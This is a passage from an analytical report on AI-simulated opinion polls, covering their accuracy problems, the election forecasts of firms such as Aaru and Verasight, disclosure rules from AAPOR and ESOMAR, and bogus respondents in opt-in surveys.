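Digital twins, which are meant to restore some of the missing variety, have had limited success. A study covered in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) found that twins don't yet replicate the views of the individuals they are based on.

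### Missing "don't knows"

In Verasight's first test, the models almost never answered "don't know" about Trump's approval, although about 3 percent of people did. An error of 3 points hardly matters, but far more people have no opinion on less familiar subjects, and the missing "don't know" answers can then change the conclusions drawn from a poll.

The housing question in the same test asked whether people would rather limit local zoning rules so builders can put up more homes, or leave the rules alone. GPT-4o-mini produced almost no "don't knows", overstated support for both sides, and put the wrong side ahead. For example, if 30 percent of the public favoured a change, 25 percent opposed it and 45 percent had never thought about it, a simulation without "don't knows" might report 58 percent in favour and 42 percent against. An advocacy group could publish this as majority support for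 a change that only 30 percent favour.

In June Verasight told the model in the prompt what share of people to expect to have no opinion, 2 to 5 percent for presidential approval and much higher for obscure policies. This is sensible if the aim is a realistic total, but researchers can't then use the simulation to estimate how many people lack an opinion. The instruction also works only if the researchers have correctly judged how obscure the subject is.

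What people know is harder to simulate than their lack of an opinion. The worst result in the June study came from a question that described the Venezuela strikes and asked how much people had seen, read or heard about them. A language model that has just read a description of an event has to guess how many people haven't heard of it. Aaru's figure for how many Americans know about their country's high maternal mortality rate was a similar guess.

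### Small changes to the prompt

Changing only the order in which a prompt lists a person's traits can move a topline estimate by 10 points or more. The order shouldn't matter, because a woman who is 52, Catholic and a Democrat is the same woman if the prompt mentions her religion first.

Human surveys also have order effects, so pollsters shuffle questions and answer options. Those effects come from how people react to what they read or hear, but nothing in a human interview corresponds to the order in which a persona's traits are listed. Researchers can easily shuffle the traits from one persona to the next and average out some of the arbitrary variation. The average may still be wrong, because shuffling removes only error that depends on the order.

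Larger changes also have unpredictable results. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, Verasight switched to GPT-5, had it reason step by step, and added each person's voting record and opinion of Trump's tariff policy to the prompt. The estimate of voting intentions improved, but the estimate of Trump's approval got worse, and the estimate of opinion on immigration was badly off in every version. Relevant information about a person usually helps an ordinary statistical model, because the model has learned from data how that information relates to the answer. A language model has learned from text, and may give a fact in the prompt far too much weight.

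In June, however, step-by-step reasoning was the most useful change, cutting the average error from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Verasight knew this only because it had the human answers. A client who simulates a new question cannot know which prompt is best, and might reasonably pick the one whose result looks most plausible.

The 6.6-point figure may make the method look slightly better than it is, because Morris and colleagues tried several versions against the same 16 questions and kept what worked. Some of the improvement could be luck that wouldn't carry over to other questions. Anyone who adjusts a method while looking at the right answers runs this risk, even if, like Morris and colleagues, they have no commercial reason to make the simulation look good.

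Simulated answers can also change because a company updates its model. Bisbee and colleagues got different results when they repeated an exercise with the same prompt after an update to ChatGPT. If a simulated poll shows support for a policy falling from 55 to 49 percent between March and June, the cause could be an update in May. Researchers can avoid this by keeping to one fixed version of a model, but they will then be using an increasingly old one. Even perfectly stable answers may be inaccurate. Jahn and his colleagues found that synthetic respondents gave consistent answers about plant-based meat that didn't match people's.

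### Who ran the tests

Verasight sells surveys of people, so it benefits from a finding that AI can't replace respondents. Its June study appears on a page that invites readers to become customers. Most of the numbers on simulated attitudes in the past two years come from Verasight, which weakens the evidence.

Several things count in Verasight's favour. It published its prompts and the wording of all 16 questions, so a simulation company that doubts the results can repeat the test. It reported the two good results prominently. Its interests are also less one-sided than they look, because it could sell interviews to other firms if simulations of this kind became popular. This simulation relied on about 15,000 interviews, which would cost another firm $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel.

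Any single figure for the accuracy of silicon sampling mostly reflects the mix of questions. The error on Verasight's worst question was seven times the error on its best, so a tester with an interest in the result could distort it most by choosing the questions. A rival using only the six easiest of the 16 questions could truthfully report an average error of 3.7 points. The average for the six hardest would be 10.0.

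Pew doesn't sell surveys in the same way, but its reputation depends on its panel, and it judged the twins against its own kind of polling. Only about 3 percent of the people Pew tries to recruit answer a given survey. When the panel and the twins differ by a few points, the panel could be wrong.

Pew Research Center's panel is still a better standard than most, because bots have little to gain from it. In its May interview, Pew calculates that someone running five bot accounts, each completing 200 opt-in surveys a day for $1 each, could earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's panel, where members can't open extra accounts and take fewer than two surveys a month, the same person would make about $22 a month. A company that tests its simulation against an opt-in survey may be comparing AI answers partly with other AI answers, and would then overestimate how closely its simulation matches real people.

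University researchers who don't sell surveys have found some of the same problems. Two years before Pew's experiment, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied too little and were too sensitive to prompts, and Barrie and Cerina reported somewhat similar results. This agreement makes it unlikely that the polling industry invented the failures, though the academic studies don't confirm Verasight's exact figures.

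### How far the results reach commercial systems

Neither Pew nor Verasight tested Aaru, Electric Twin or Simile. Those companies use data that the testers didn't have, such as purchases, clients' own records and long interviews. StatSocial, which sells digital twins based on people's recorded behaviour and interests, argues in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* that Verasight gave its models only a few demographic facts about each person, and that hundreds of observed signals per person would close the gap between simulated and real answers.

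The objection is a fair criticism of Verasight's first test but less so of the later ones, which added voting records or attitudes and weren't consistently more accurate. None of the tests used purchase or browsing data, which might still help. StatSocial deserves some credit for also mentioning a large preregistered 2025 study, in which AI twins built from extensive data about each person predicted that person's exact answers only modestly well.

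By its own count, fewer than half of its comparisons with real surveys (19 of more than 40) had an average error below 5 points. StatSocial's *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2* reports an average error of 3.3 points and advertises "probability-panel accuracy", but the same document gives the typical error of a probability panel as 1 to 3 points. An error of 3.3 points would still be about half of Verasight's. We can't tell whether StatSocial's system is better or its questions were easier without a test in which both companies simulate answers to the same questions.

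The Electric Twin-funded study of seven sampling services has a similar limitation. According to CMOtech Asia, the study presents synthetic audiences as a possible tool for exploratory work before a company commissions a larger study of people. This claim is much more modest than saying they can replace respondents, and nothing in Pew's or Verasight's results contradicts it.

Some of the failures look easier to fix than others. A company can ask for probabilities instead of single answers, shuffle its prompts, build its personas from real people so that party and vote agree, and buy better data on groups that a language model has little information about. Verasight's results don't show how much a firm with $100 million could improve its simulated answers with these fixes.

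With unfamiliar questions, the difficulty is a lack of information rather than poor engineering. A record of what someone bought last year doesn't show whether they have heard of an air strike last week. Morris and colleagues think that training a model further on survey data could reduce its errors, but that for new events a company would have to run original surveys first, "defeating the purpose" of the simulation. They overstate this a little, because a company could ask 1,000 people five questions about a new event and simulate the answers to another fifty. The result might well be better than a simulation without any interviews, and the company could check by asking the same people a few of the fifty questions.

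## Whether simulations can forecast elections

Elections test a simulation more firmly than surveys do because officials count the ballots. A company that claims to be more accurate than the polls can publish a forecast before election day and compare it with the result.

### Why past elections are a weak test

Most tests have used past elections, and Verasight says a trial on past outcomes "cannot separate modelling skill from memory". A language model's training text contains the results of those elections, along with years of articles about which voters decided them. If a model playing a Wisconsin factory worker in 2016 votes for Trump, it may have inferred the choice from the persona or learned from later articles that such workers swung to Trump.

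Telling the model to pretend that it is October 2016 doesn't remove what it has learned since. The tester knows the result too, and can adjust the prompt until the simulation matches it. GPT-3's simulated votes hint at the problem. Its training text ended in 2019, and the largest of its three errors, 6 points, was for 2020, the only one of the three elections that it couldn't have read about. (Three elections are too few to establish a pattern.)

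The test that Aaru offers its clients is better in this respect. If a client provides an old survey that it never published, the model can't have been trained on the results.

### Aaru's forecast for 2024

Aaru did publish a forecast before the 2024 presidential election. On 2 November, three days before the vote, it gave Kamala Harris a 50.5 percent chance of winning. Silver Bulletin gave her 48.2 percent on the same day. Chua (2024), in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, then published Aaru's odds for the swing states, based on a thousand or more simulated voters in each. Donald Trump won all seven:

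| State | Aaru's chance of a Trump win |
|---|---|
| Arizona | 73.3% |
| North Carolina | 62.1% |
| Georgia | 61.8% |
| Wisconsin | 49.1% |
| Pennsylvania | 47.6% |
| Nevada | 46.6% |
| Michigan | 36.7% |

Aaru also favoured the winners of two Senate races, in Montana and Nebraska, but it gave Sherrod Brown a 54.2 percent chance of winning in Ohio, where he lost.

Aaru co-founder Cameron Fink defended the forecast the day after the election. Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) quotes him saying that "53-47 is not significantly different from 48-52" and that Aaru was "within the margin of error".

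If Fink's figures are chances of winning, he is right that 53 percent is close to a coin toss, but a margin of error is irrelevant. If they are shares of the vote, the margin of error is too small to explain the miss, because 53 is 5 points from 48 and the margin for 1,000 randomly chosen people is 3.1 points. The formula for that margin doesn't apply to simulated voters anyway. A company that relied on it could excuse a worse miss by simulating fewer voters, since the margin for 100 is nearly 10 points.

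The coin-toss part of the defence is reasonable. Aaru gave the actual outcome a 49.5 percent chance and Silver Bulletin gave it 51.8, so the result is barely any evidence that one forecast was better. Three political scientists' models predicted that Harris would win the Electoral College, and five predicted that Trump would. Aaru's state odds were slightly better than giving Trump a 50 percent chance everywhere. The average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, a standard score for probabilities, was 0.226 for Aaru and would have been 0.25 for 50 percent everywhere. But the swing states tend to move together, so their results provide little more evidence than a single state's would.

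Aaru had earlier made a less cautious prediction. *No people, no problem* (Albergotti, 2024) reported in September that Aaru predicted Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points, but Trump won it by about 1.5.

Chua argues that Aaru's simulation doesn't have to be more accurate than polls, because one that is no less accurate can still be faster and cheaper. That argument would hold if the simulation worked without polls. But Aaru's agents read the news up to the last weekend of the campaign, when much of the news was about polls, so a forecast as accurate as the polls may depend heavily on them.

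An informal experiment from October 2026 suggests how much access to polls and betting markets can affect a chatbot's forecast. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots who would win control of Congress. After reading polls and betting markets, all ten picked the Democrats to take the Senate. Without that material, six of the ten picked the Republicans, who lost the Senate by 56 seats to 44. Wheeler writes a partisan newsletter, and the chatbots gave their own forecasts rather than playing voters, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with simulated voters.

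### Near-perfect hits

Aaru's most impressive claims are about primaries in New York. According to Albergotti, it predicted George Latimer's win over Congressman Jamaal Bowman in June 2024 to within 371 votes. Roytburg (2026) reports in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* that Aaru simulated New York City's mayoral primary and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. She puts turnout at nearly 2 million, which fits the November 2025 general election much better than the primary, so it isn't clear which contest Aaru simulated. Both reports appeared after the votes, and neither links to a forecast Aaru published beforehand.

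An error of 2,000 votes in 2 million is 0.1 percent. Albergotti writes that Aaru usually questions about 5,000 agents. Even a perfect random sample of 5,000 people would come within 0.1 points of the true result only about one time in nine, so a forecast this close involves luck. A poor method with a typical error of 5 points would still come that close about once in 60 attempts. Aaru's accurate forecasts would be much stronger evidence if it also published its inaccurate ones.

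Aaru doesn't appear to have published a forecast of the 2026 midterms. Smaller projects have been trying the method. *Predicting Political Outcomes*, by dbarkhuff, presents one of them, Synthetic Polling, as a supplement for races that have no polls. A simulation could be useful in those races even if it were less accurate than a good poll.

### Verasight's test on the 2026 Senate races

The most informative public test comes from Verasight, the survey company that earlier tested simulated answers to questions about attitudes. Morris, Leff and Enns drew 1,000 personas per state for 14 competitive Senate races, calibrated to the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party loyalty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol estimated how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate. The team froze the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

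They measured the error on the two-party margin, which is the gap between the Democrat and the Republican when other candidates are left out. If a forecast has the Democrat ahead by 2 points and she wins by 6, the error is 4 points. To combine the races, Verasight used the root-mean-square error:

root-mean-square error = √( sum of squared errors / number of races )

If a forecaster misses three races by 2, 4 and 12 points, the average miss is 6 points. The squares of the misses are 4, 16 and 144, which average 54.7, and the square root of that is 7.4. This second figure is higher because squaring gives large misses more weight.

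The last row of the table is calculated from the two above it, by subtracting the square of the average lean from the square of the total error and taking the root:

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Races with the winner ahead | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Root-mean-square error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Error without that lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

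An error on the margin is about twice the error on each candidate's share, so the simulation was typically off by about 4 points per candidate. That isn't absurd for a method with no new interviews, though it relied on earlier ones indirectly through Pew's figures.

Morris (2026) argues in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that the polls leaned Republican mostly because of turnout. Pollsters reached a politically representative sample of the public but misjudged which people would vote. Trump won in 2024 by 1.5 points, while 2026 voters had preferred Harris by about 5 points. A simulation calibrated to the 2024 result would also lean Republican unless it accounted for this change in who voted, however well the model imitated each voter.

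But the simulation also had trouble predicting how people would vote. It did worst on voters without firm party ties, who were the young, independents who lean to neither party, and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Interviews were much more accurate for people who hadn't voted in 2024. Morris's final poll found that they favored the Democrats 70 to 22 percent, close to the 71 to 25 split in the Voter Poll, a large survey of people who voted in the election.

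Verasight also checked the simulation's subgroups against the Voter Poll. The simulation generally got the direction of the divides between them right, with a correlation of 0.79, but made the divides too small. Verasight, which advertises the accuracy of its own 2026 polls, contributed data to the Voter Poll, so this check isn't fully independent of the company. The Senate results don't have this problem.

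### How much 14 races can show

A difference of one correctly predicted winner is too small to count as evidence. The gap between 8.3 and 6.4 is weaker evidence than it looks, because about two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's larger lean towards Republicans. All 14 races took place in the same national climate, so that lean amounts to little more than one observation.

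If Democrats had done 7.4 points worse in every state and neither set of forecasts had changed, the simulation and the polls would have tied, with errors of 6.3 points each. The polls would have been 3.6 points too Democratic. That miss is about as large as the real one, and Morris says polls usually missed in that direction from 2014 to 2024, so Verasight could have reported a tie in a year like those.

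The rest of the gap, 6.0 points against 5.1, depends less on the national result. But even if the 14 races were unrelated, each figure would be uncertain by about a fifth, or roughly 1 point. Comparing both methods on the same races removes some of that uncertainty, though probably not enough to rule out chance as the cause of the gap.

Pollsters also differ from one another by more than the simulation differed from the average. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared final polls in six toss-up Senate races and found average errors ranging from 2.1 points for the New York Times/Siena poll to 7.15 for Emerson. These figures aren't directly comparable with Verasight's, since they are plain averages of polls taken closer to the vote, and Emerson polled only four of the six races. They do suggest that a campaign choosing between a simulation and a poll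 should consider which pollster would conduct the poll.

A smaller worry is that Verasight used preliminary returns from 5 November, two days after the election. Late ballots have since widened the Democrats' national lead in the House vote, from 13.5 points on 10 November (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026) to about 14.2 by 5 December. If every Senate margin in the test moved 1 point towards the Democrats, the errors would rise to about 9.0 for the simulation and 7.0 for the polls, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

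So Verasight's main finding, that synthetic polls did not beat real ones, is correct for these races. Ranking the two methods in general would require testing them on several elections, including some in which the polls lean the other way.

### A simulation that leaned the other way

Another simulation of the midterms was too favourable to Democrats. In *Polling Without People* (PS: Political Science & Politics), Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) based their personas on research into the mental steps involved in answering a survey. Each persona had a biography and memories of important events. The researchers randomly assigned some personas to form a judgement from the news and others to recall an opinion without seeing any news. The model then worked through turnout and candidate choice in stages. The team used MRP to turn one week of simulated answers into national and district estimates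 for the House.

The simulated poll showed Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits had been less favourable to Democrats. Personas who read the news were more favourable than those who didn't, but that difference was very uncertain. Jonaitis and colleagues concluded that their additions had moved the answers in the right direction, but they saw the gap from the polls as part of a persistent leftward bias.

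The Democrats' lead is now about 14.2 points, so the simulation was 4.5 points too high and the polling average 5.5 points too low. The simulation was slightly closer, but this is one national figure from one week. It is weak evidence for the method, about as weak as the Senate test's evidence against it. A simulation with a fixed bias towards Democrats will compare well with the polls whenever the polls underestimate Democrats.

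Verasight's simulation leaned Republican and the House simulation leaned Democratic, which complicates FiftyPlusOne's argument that simulations all tend to err in the same direction, although the two covered different contests. Averaging the House simulation with the polls would have given a lead of 13.7 points, almost exactly right, whereas adding Verasight's simulation to the Senate averages would have increased their Republican lean. In October, nobody had a record of past forecasts to help them choose which simulation to add.

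### Questions with no ballot to check them

Some successful forecasts would prove very little. Every forecaster listed by Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, gave Democrats at least an 84 percent chance of winning the House, so a company could have predicted that result from news coverage. A run of advance forecasts that beat the polling averages in close races would show that a simulation can predict votes, and critics who call the method useless would have to concede the point.

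An accurate election forecast wouldn't show that the same system can estimate how many people trust nurses, since the simulation that Morris and colleagues tested in June did far better on voting intentions than on newer subjects. A simulation's makers can also calibrate their personas to the last official election result, but there is no official result for trust in nurses.

Pollsters face a version of this objection, since they also cite election results as evidence that their other findings are sound. But they have a better reason to, because the same people answer both the question about voting and the question about nurses. If a sample is right about the vote, that is some evidence that it resembles the public. A model's answers to the two questions, however, draw on different parts of its training text, and accurate text about elections does not correct poor text about nurses.

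A wrong forecast isn't conclusive either, because a simulation, like a poll, might describe opinion correctly and misjudge turnout. In September and October, the published polls were well short of the final result, but people who told Morris's pollsters that they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, which was close to it.

Referendums would be a more useful test than candidate races, because they produce an official count on a policy question and voters often depart from their party's position. Verasight has also simulated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, before its results were public. Once published, the results can be used to check the simulation against answers that weren't available to GPT-6 Sol, though these will again be survey answers rather than an official count.

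## Whether simulated polls damage trust, and whether labels are enough

A wrong figure may circulate for years if there is no election result to check it against. Weatherby and Recht predict that simulated figures will pass for knowledge and that people will stop believing polls. Simulated polls could do this damage if readers mistake them for surveys or lose faith in all polls, if the published figures change people's opinions, or if later models learn from simulated results as if they came from people.

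### Readers who mistake a simulation for a survey

The Axios stories show that this can happen. A phrase such as "88 percent of Americans" reads the same whether the number comes from interviews or from a model, and FiftyPlusOne said that Axios's write-up "looks like any other poll release". The stories don't show how many readers they misled.

Fabricated polls give a better idea of how widely a result can spread before anyone checks it. The polling firm Median Strategies shut down in August 2026 after admitting that it had faked polls on the Los Angeles mayor's race and Wisconsin's Democratic primary, according to News/Talk 1130 WISN's *Polling Firm Shuts Down After Admitting Fake Polls Were 'Social Experiment'* (2026). AAPOR (2026) writes that at least one news outlet, some polling aggregators and a political candidate had shared the results. It also writes that the answers "were simply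 made up", so the episode is evidence about how newsrooms check polls, not about AI.

In *Reading the 2026 Polls*, Michael Traugott (2026), a former president of AAPOR, writes that newsrooms fall for such polls because they cover elections as a horse race and always want the latest number, and because local outlets rarely have a polling expert. He advises journalists to ask for the questionnaire, the sponsor, the sample, the dates and the weighting. Anyone who had asked for these before reporting on Heartland Forward's simulation would have found most of them missing. The checklist is less useful against someone determined to fake a poll. By Traugott's account, the firm Research 2000 gave the website Daily Kos a methodology section and a sample questionnaire for polls it had never conducted.

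### Distrust of polls in general

If readers know that some published polls are simulations but can't tell which, they have a reason to trust all of them slightly less. Suppose polls typically miss by 4 points and simulations by 8, and one published result in ten is a simulation. The typical error across all of them is √(0.9 × 4² + 0.1 × 8²), or about 4.6 points, compared with 4 for real polls alone.

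People may well react more strongly than that, since they remember an exposed fake more easily than a dozen accurate polls. Tewari argues that presenting simulated answers as surveys of people can erode trust in polling. Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, describes pollsters' frustration at the bogus polls of 2026. But these are the worries of people who know polling, and neither article measures what the public thinks.

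The closest survey evidence is about AI in general. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, an AAPOR task force report, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) cite 2025 Pew polling that found mostly unfavourable views of AI. They warn that using AI in surveys may affect the trust of both respondents and readers. This doesn't settle how people regard simulated polls or how those polls affect the reputation of real ones. Someone who dislikes chatbots might value a poll of people more once they can compare it with a simulated one.

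Distrust would do more harm if it led people to stop taking part in polls as well as to dismiss the results, especially if one party's supporters dropped out more than the other's. Weighting by party could correct much of the resulting bias, but not if the supporters who dropped out held different views from those who stayed. This is also conjecture.

### Published figures that shift opinion

Some people back whichever side seems to be winning, which political scientists call the bandwagon effect. Others back the underdog, so the two reactions can partly cancel out. Polls also influence donors, volunteers and tactical voters, who want to support a candidate with a chance of winning. A false poll should have the same effects as a true one for as long as people believe it.

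The fabricated Wedgewood polls are the obvious recent case. Greene (2026), in *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates*, reports the firm's claim that its fabrications were an "experimental project" to expose weaknesses in the polling industry. The "may" in the title is appropriate, because proving that a candidate lost votes would require separating the effect of the fake polls from the effects of the real polls and everything else in the campaign.

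A single story about a policy probably changes public support very little. A simulation might, for example, overstate support for a policy by 10 points. If 5 percent of adults saw the figure, and support among them moved a tenth of the way towards it, national support would rise by 0.05 points. Even if half of all adults saw it, the rise would be half a point.

The effect could be greater if the readers were legislators. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about elites who ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer back to the public. A simulation could then influence opinion even if no one published it, and a label on a news story would not help.

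### Models that learn from simulated polls

FiftyPlusOne warns of a loop in which simulations draw on polls that themselves contain simulated answers. A simple model shows when this would matter. Let *s* be the share of a published figure that comes from interviews, and suppose the interviews are accurate. The rest comes from a simulation that repeats the last published figure and adds its own bias, *b*:

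new figure = s × true figure + (1 − s) × (last figure + b)

After many rounds the figure stops moving. Setting the new figure equal to the last one gives the error that remains:

lasting error = b × (1 − s) / s

With a bias of 2 points, the results are:

| Share from interviews | Lasting error | First movement after a 10-point change in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2 points | 9 points |
| 77% | 0.6 | 7.7 |
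| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 20% | 8 | 2 |

The error builds up because each simulation adds its bias to a figure that already contains the bias of earlier simulations. Without any interviews, the error would grow by 2 points every round.

The second row matches the Public Sentiment Institute's survey in March, in which real people made up 77 percent of the sample. Even if every pollster did the same, the loop would add little to the error. The loop becomes dangerous when interviews make up only a small share of the sample, which could happen first on subjects that few people pay to ask about.

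Some parts of the loop already exist. Verasight's simulations, for example, rely on earlier survey results, though those came from people. FiftyPlusOne gives no example of a complete loop and introduces the idea with an "if", so for now it is more a risk worth guarding against than a harm anyone has observed.

### What the disclosure rules require

The usual remedy is to make researchers disclose their methods. ICC/ESOMAR (2025), the international code of the market research industry, defines synthetic data and synthetic personas and requires researchers to tell clients when they use either. When the findings are published, both the researcher and the client must disclose whether synthetic data played a significant role and how far humans oversaw the work. The explanation of the method must also be clear to the public.

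AAPOR's rules are more detailed and more recent. AAPOR sent members a draft on 25 March 2026 (AAPOR, *Call for Comments*, 2026). Its executive council then unanimously approved a revised version, and members began voting on 6 May (AAPOR, *Your Vote Matters*, 2026). The March draft already reserved the words "poll" and "survey" for data from people, so Weatherby and Recht's essay, which appeared on 6 April, can't have prompted that rule.

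The final AAPOR code requires researchers to identify a simulation, explain how they generated the responses, give the number of human responses, and say what checks people made on the AI's output. Readers shouldn't have to follow several links to find all this.

The draft also required researchers who had not used AI to say so. The committee explained that readers could otherwise not tell whether a researcher had skipped a step or just failed to mention it. The final code drops that requirement, so when a report doesn't mention AI, readers still can't tell whether the researchers used it. The count of human responses partly makes up for this, because an honest report of a fully simulated exercise would have to give that count as zero.

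Rothschild and colleagues advise against reporting the number of synthetic responses, since it depends on technical details and readers can learn little about bias from it. Yet they begin their own example statement for a simulation by mentioning "500 synthetic responses", and then say that a margin of error "cannot be produced from synthetic responses".

News organisations' published standards mostly deal with synthetic data indirectly. *ABC News' polling methodology and standards* (Langer, 2025) doesn't mention it, but requires a full questionnaire, complete results, a detailed statement of method and, in nearly all cases, a probability sample. It makes no exception for proprietary research. A simulation can't meet the requirement for a probability sample, however much its makers disclose. CNN's standards date from 2019, before the term "silicon sampling" was in use. According to KXLF's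 *CNN debuts new polling standards as 2020 race heats up* (2019), they rest on the principle that journalists should consider how a source "knows what they say they know".

Ballotpedia, an online political encyclopedia, bases its guidelines on the Associated Press stylebook and requires a poll to disclose its questions, results, method and margin of error. This requirement is a weaker barrier, because a company could apply the usual formula to its synthetic respondents and publish a meaningless margin. An editor who treats the margin of error as a sign of quality would then prefer the misleading simulation to one that followed the task force's advice.

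### The maternal health simulation under these rules

The comparison below shows what a reader would have learned if AAPOR's AI rules had existed when Heartland Forward published its results and Heartland Forward had followed them. AAPOR members adopted the rules three months after publication, so the comparison isn't a charge of misconduct.

| AAPOR's rule | Heartland Forward's topline sheet |
|---|---|
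| Don't call AI-generated data a poll | Has the title *Maternal Health Poll* |
| Identify AI-created cases | Mentions "simulating thousands of individuals" at the end |
| Give the number of human responses | Doesn't say that there were none |
| Explain how AI generated the responses | Gives a brief, general description |
| Give the exact questions and answer options | Missing |
| Give the dates of data collection | Missing |
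| Say how people checked the output | Missing |
| Acknowledge the method's limitations | Claims that the method avoids bias |

The sheet also lacks a margin of error, and here Heartland Forward did what the task force recommends, though without explaining why.

The ICC/ESOMAR code already existed in March, and it makes clients as well as researchers responsible for ensuring that published results don't mislead. Heartland Forward could argue that it disclosed the simulation, but it would have more trouble defending its press release, which described the simulation as a survey of adults. However, both codes are self-regulation and lack the force of law.

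Axios is a news outlet, so the researchers' codes don't govern what it prints. Under ABC's standards, the story could not have included the figure on trust, because there was no questionnaire or probability sample. Axios added an editor's note to identify what kind of company Aaru is, but AAPOR would require many other facts.

### Whether to withhold the word "poll"

News stories can omit a label while reporting the results. Both Axios stories, as first published, included Heartland Forward's results but not its mention of the simulation. People who oppose calling simulations "polls" want the name given to the results to show how they were produced, so that a reporter who copies only the headline still includes a warning.

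Rothschild and colleagues also argue from the meaning of "poll". They point out that nobody used to need a rule that a poll must consist of people's answers, because it couldn't consist of anything else. They even object to the term "synthetic sample", because the method doesn't sample anyone, and prefer "synthetic responses". AAPOR evidently agreed, since it changed "silicon samples" in its March draft to "silicon responses" in its June code.

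There are reasonable objections to reserving the word "poll" for interviews. A newspaper reader learns more from "AI-simulated poll" than from a substitute such as "audience insights", which a company might choose if it couldn't say "poll". The restriction also gives the word a respectability that many polls don't deserve, because opt-in surveys full of careless answers would still be called polls. And the boundary is hard to draw. The code says that the word implies mainly human data, while AAPOR's summary of the changes (2026) says the restriction covers "AI-generated data alone". Under the summary's wording, the Public Sentiment Institute could still call its mixture of people and AI agents a survey, provided it identified the agents.

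The Axios stories suggest a bigger gap in the rule, because a ban on the word "poll" would still allow the phrases they used, "new findings" and "Heartland's data". The stories misled readers by stating that a majority of people trust their doctors, which presents a model's prediction as a fact about the public. "Aaru's model predicts that about half of Americans trust physicians" would have been accurate with or without the word "poll". Withholding the word is worth doing and burdens honest companies little, but a rule about how to phrase the claim itself would prevent more mistakes.

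### False respondents in real surveys

Labels can't help when a pollster doesn't know that some of the answers are worthless. Opt-in surveys have this problem with people who click through for the reward and, increasingly, with software that fills in the forms.

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, a Pew study, Mercer (2026) tested three ways of removing bogus respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 adults conducted shortly after the 2024 presidential election. The first was to ask trap questions to which the true answer is almost certainly no. Six percent of respondents said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented, and 10 percent said they had visited the International Space Station. The second was to use a commercial screening service, which asks a few questions before the survey and checks for technical signs of fraud. The third was to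 look up each person's name and address in a national database of voters and discard anyone who couldn't be found.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Screening service | Voter database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a nonsensical or otherwise suspect written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
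| Average effect of the order of answers | 7 points | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The fourth row measures how much more often people chose an option when it was listed first. Attentive respondents would rarely choose an option for that reason. Trap questions worked about as well as the screening service and discarded far fewer people.

Matching respondents to the voter database made the data worse. About half of them declined to give their name and address, so the method excluded them. Only 3 percent of this group had said yes to nearly everything, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed to give their details. Careful people were protecting their privacy, and some bogus respondents supplied details that matched, possibly somebody else's.

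Trump won by about 2 points, so the last row shows that screening made the sample's election result less accurate. Mercer explains that two errors had been cancelling out. Genuine respondents leaned too far towards Harris, while the bogus ones mostly claimed to have voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study, similar respondents said they had voted for Joe Biden in 2020, so they probably name whoever won. A pollster who judged the sample only by its election result would have thought it was fine before screening.

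Only 1 percent of the written answers looked AI-generated. That figure is two years old, and Mercer notes that subtler AI answers could have escaped detection. A Dartmouth study described in *How AI can rig polls* (2025) found that AI programs can pass common quality checks, so the screening results may not hold for the software pollsters face today.

### Which threat is larger

For now, false respondents are a more serious problem than simulated polls. They affect a method that pollsters already use widely, whereas published simulations are still so uncommon that a single one can make the news. Pew Research Center says that bogus answers have already forced news organisations to retract stories. A pollster may also be unaware of bots in the sample and report in good faith that every answer came from a person, whereas a company that simulates its respondents knows it has done so and can tell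 readers.

A company selling simulations can use the poor quality of opt-in surveys as a selling point. If a fifth of the answers in an opt-in survey are junk, and some of the junk comes from AI, a client might prefer to buy AI answers openly from a firm that can explain how it made them. The client would at least avoid paying rewards to fraudulent respondents.

But the rest of the survey still comes from people, so it would pick up most of a change in opinion that a simulation would miss. Simulation doesn't avoid all the false answers either, because a firm that builds or checks its model with opt-in data will teach it some of them.

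Simulated polls may also save less money than they seem to. Rothschild and colleagues note that opt-in panels are still fairly cheap, and they suspect that simulations are least accurate for the groups that cost most to reach. A client who fears bots could instead buy a small number of interviews from a probability panel, where faking answers at scale is much harder. With 300 respondents, sampling error alone would average about 2.3 points. The panel would also have some bias, but that bias would have to be large to make the results as inaccurate as Verasight's June simulation, which missed by 6.6 points.
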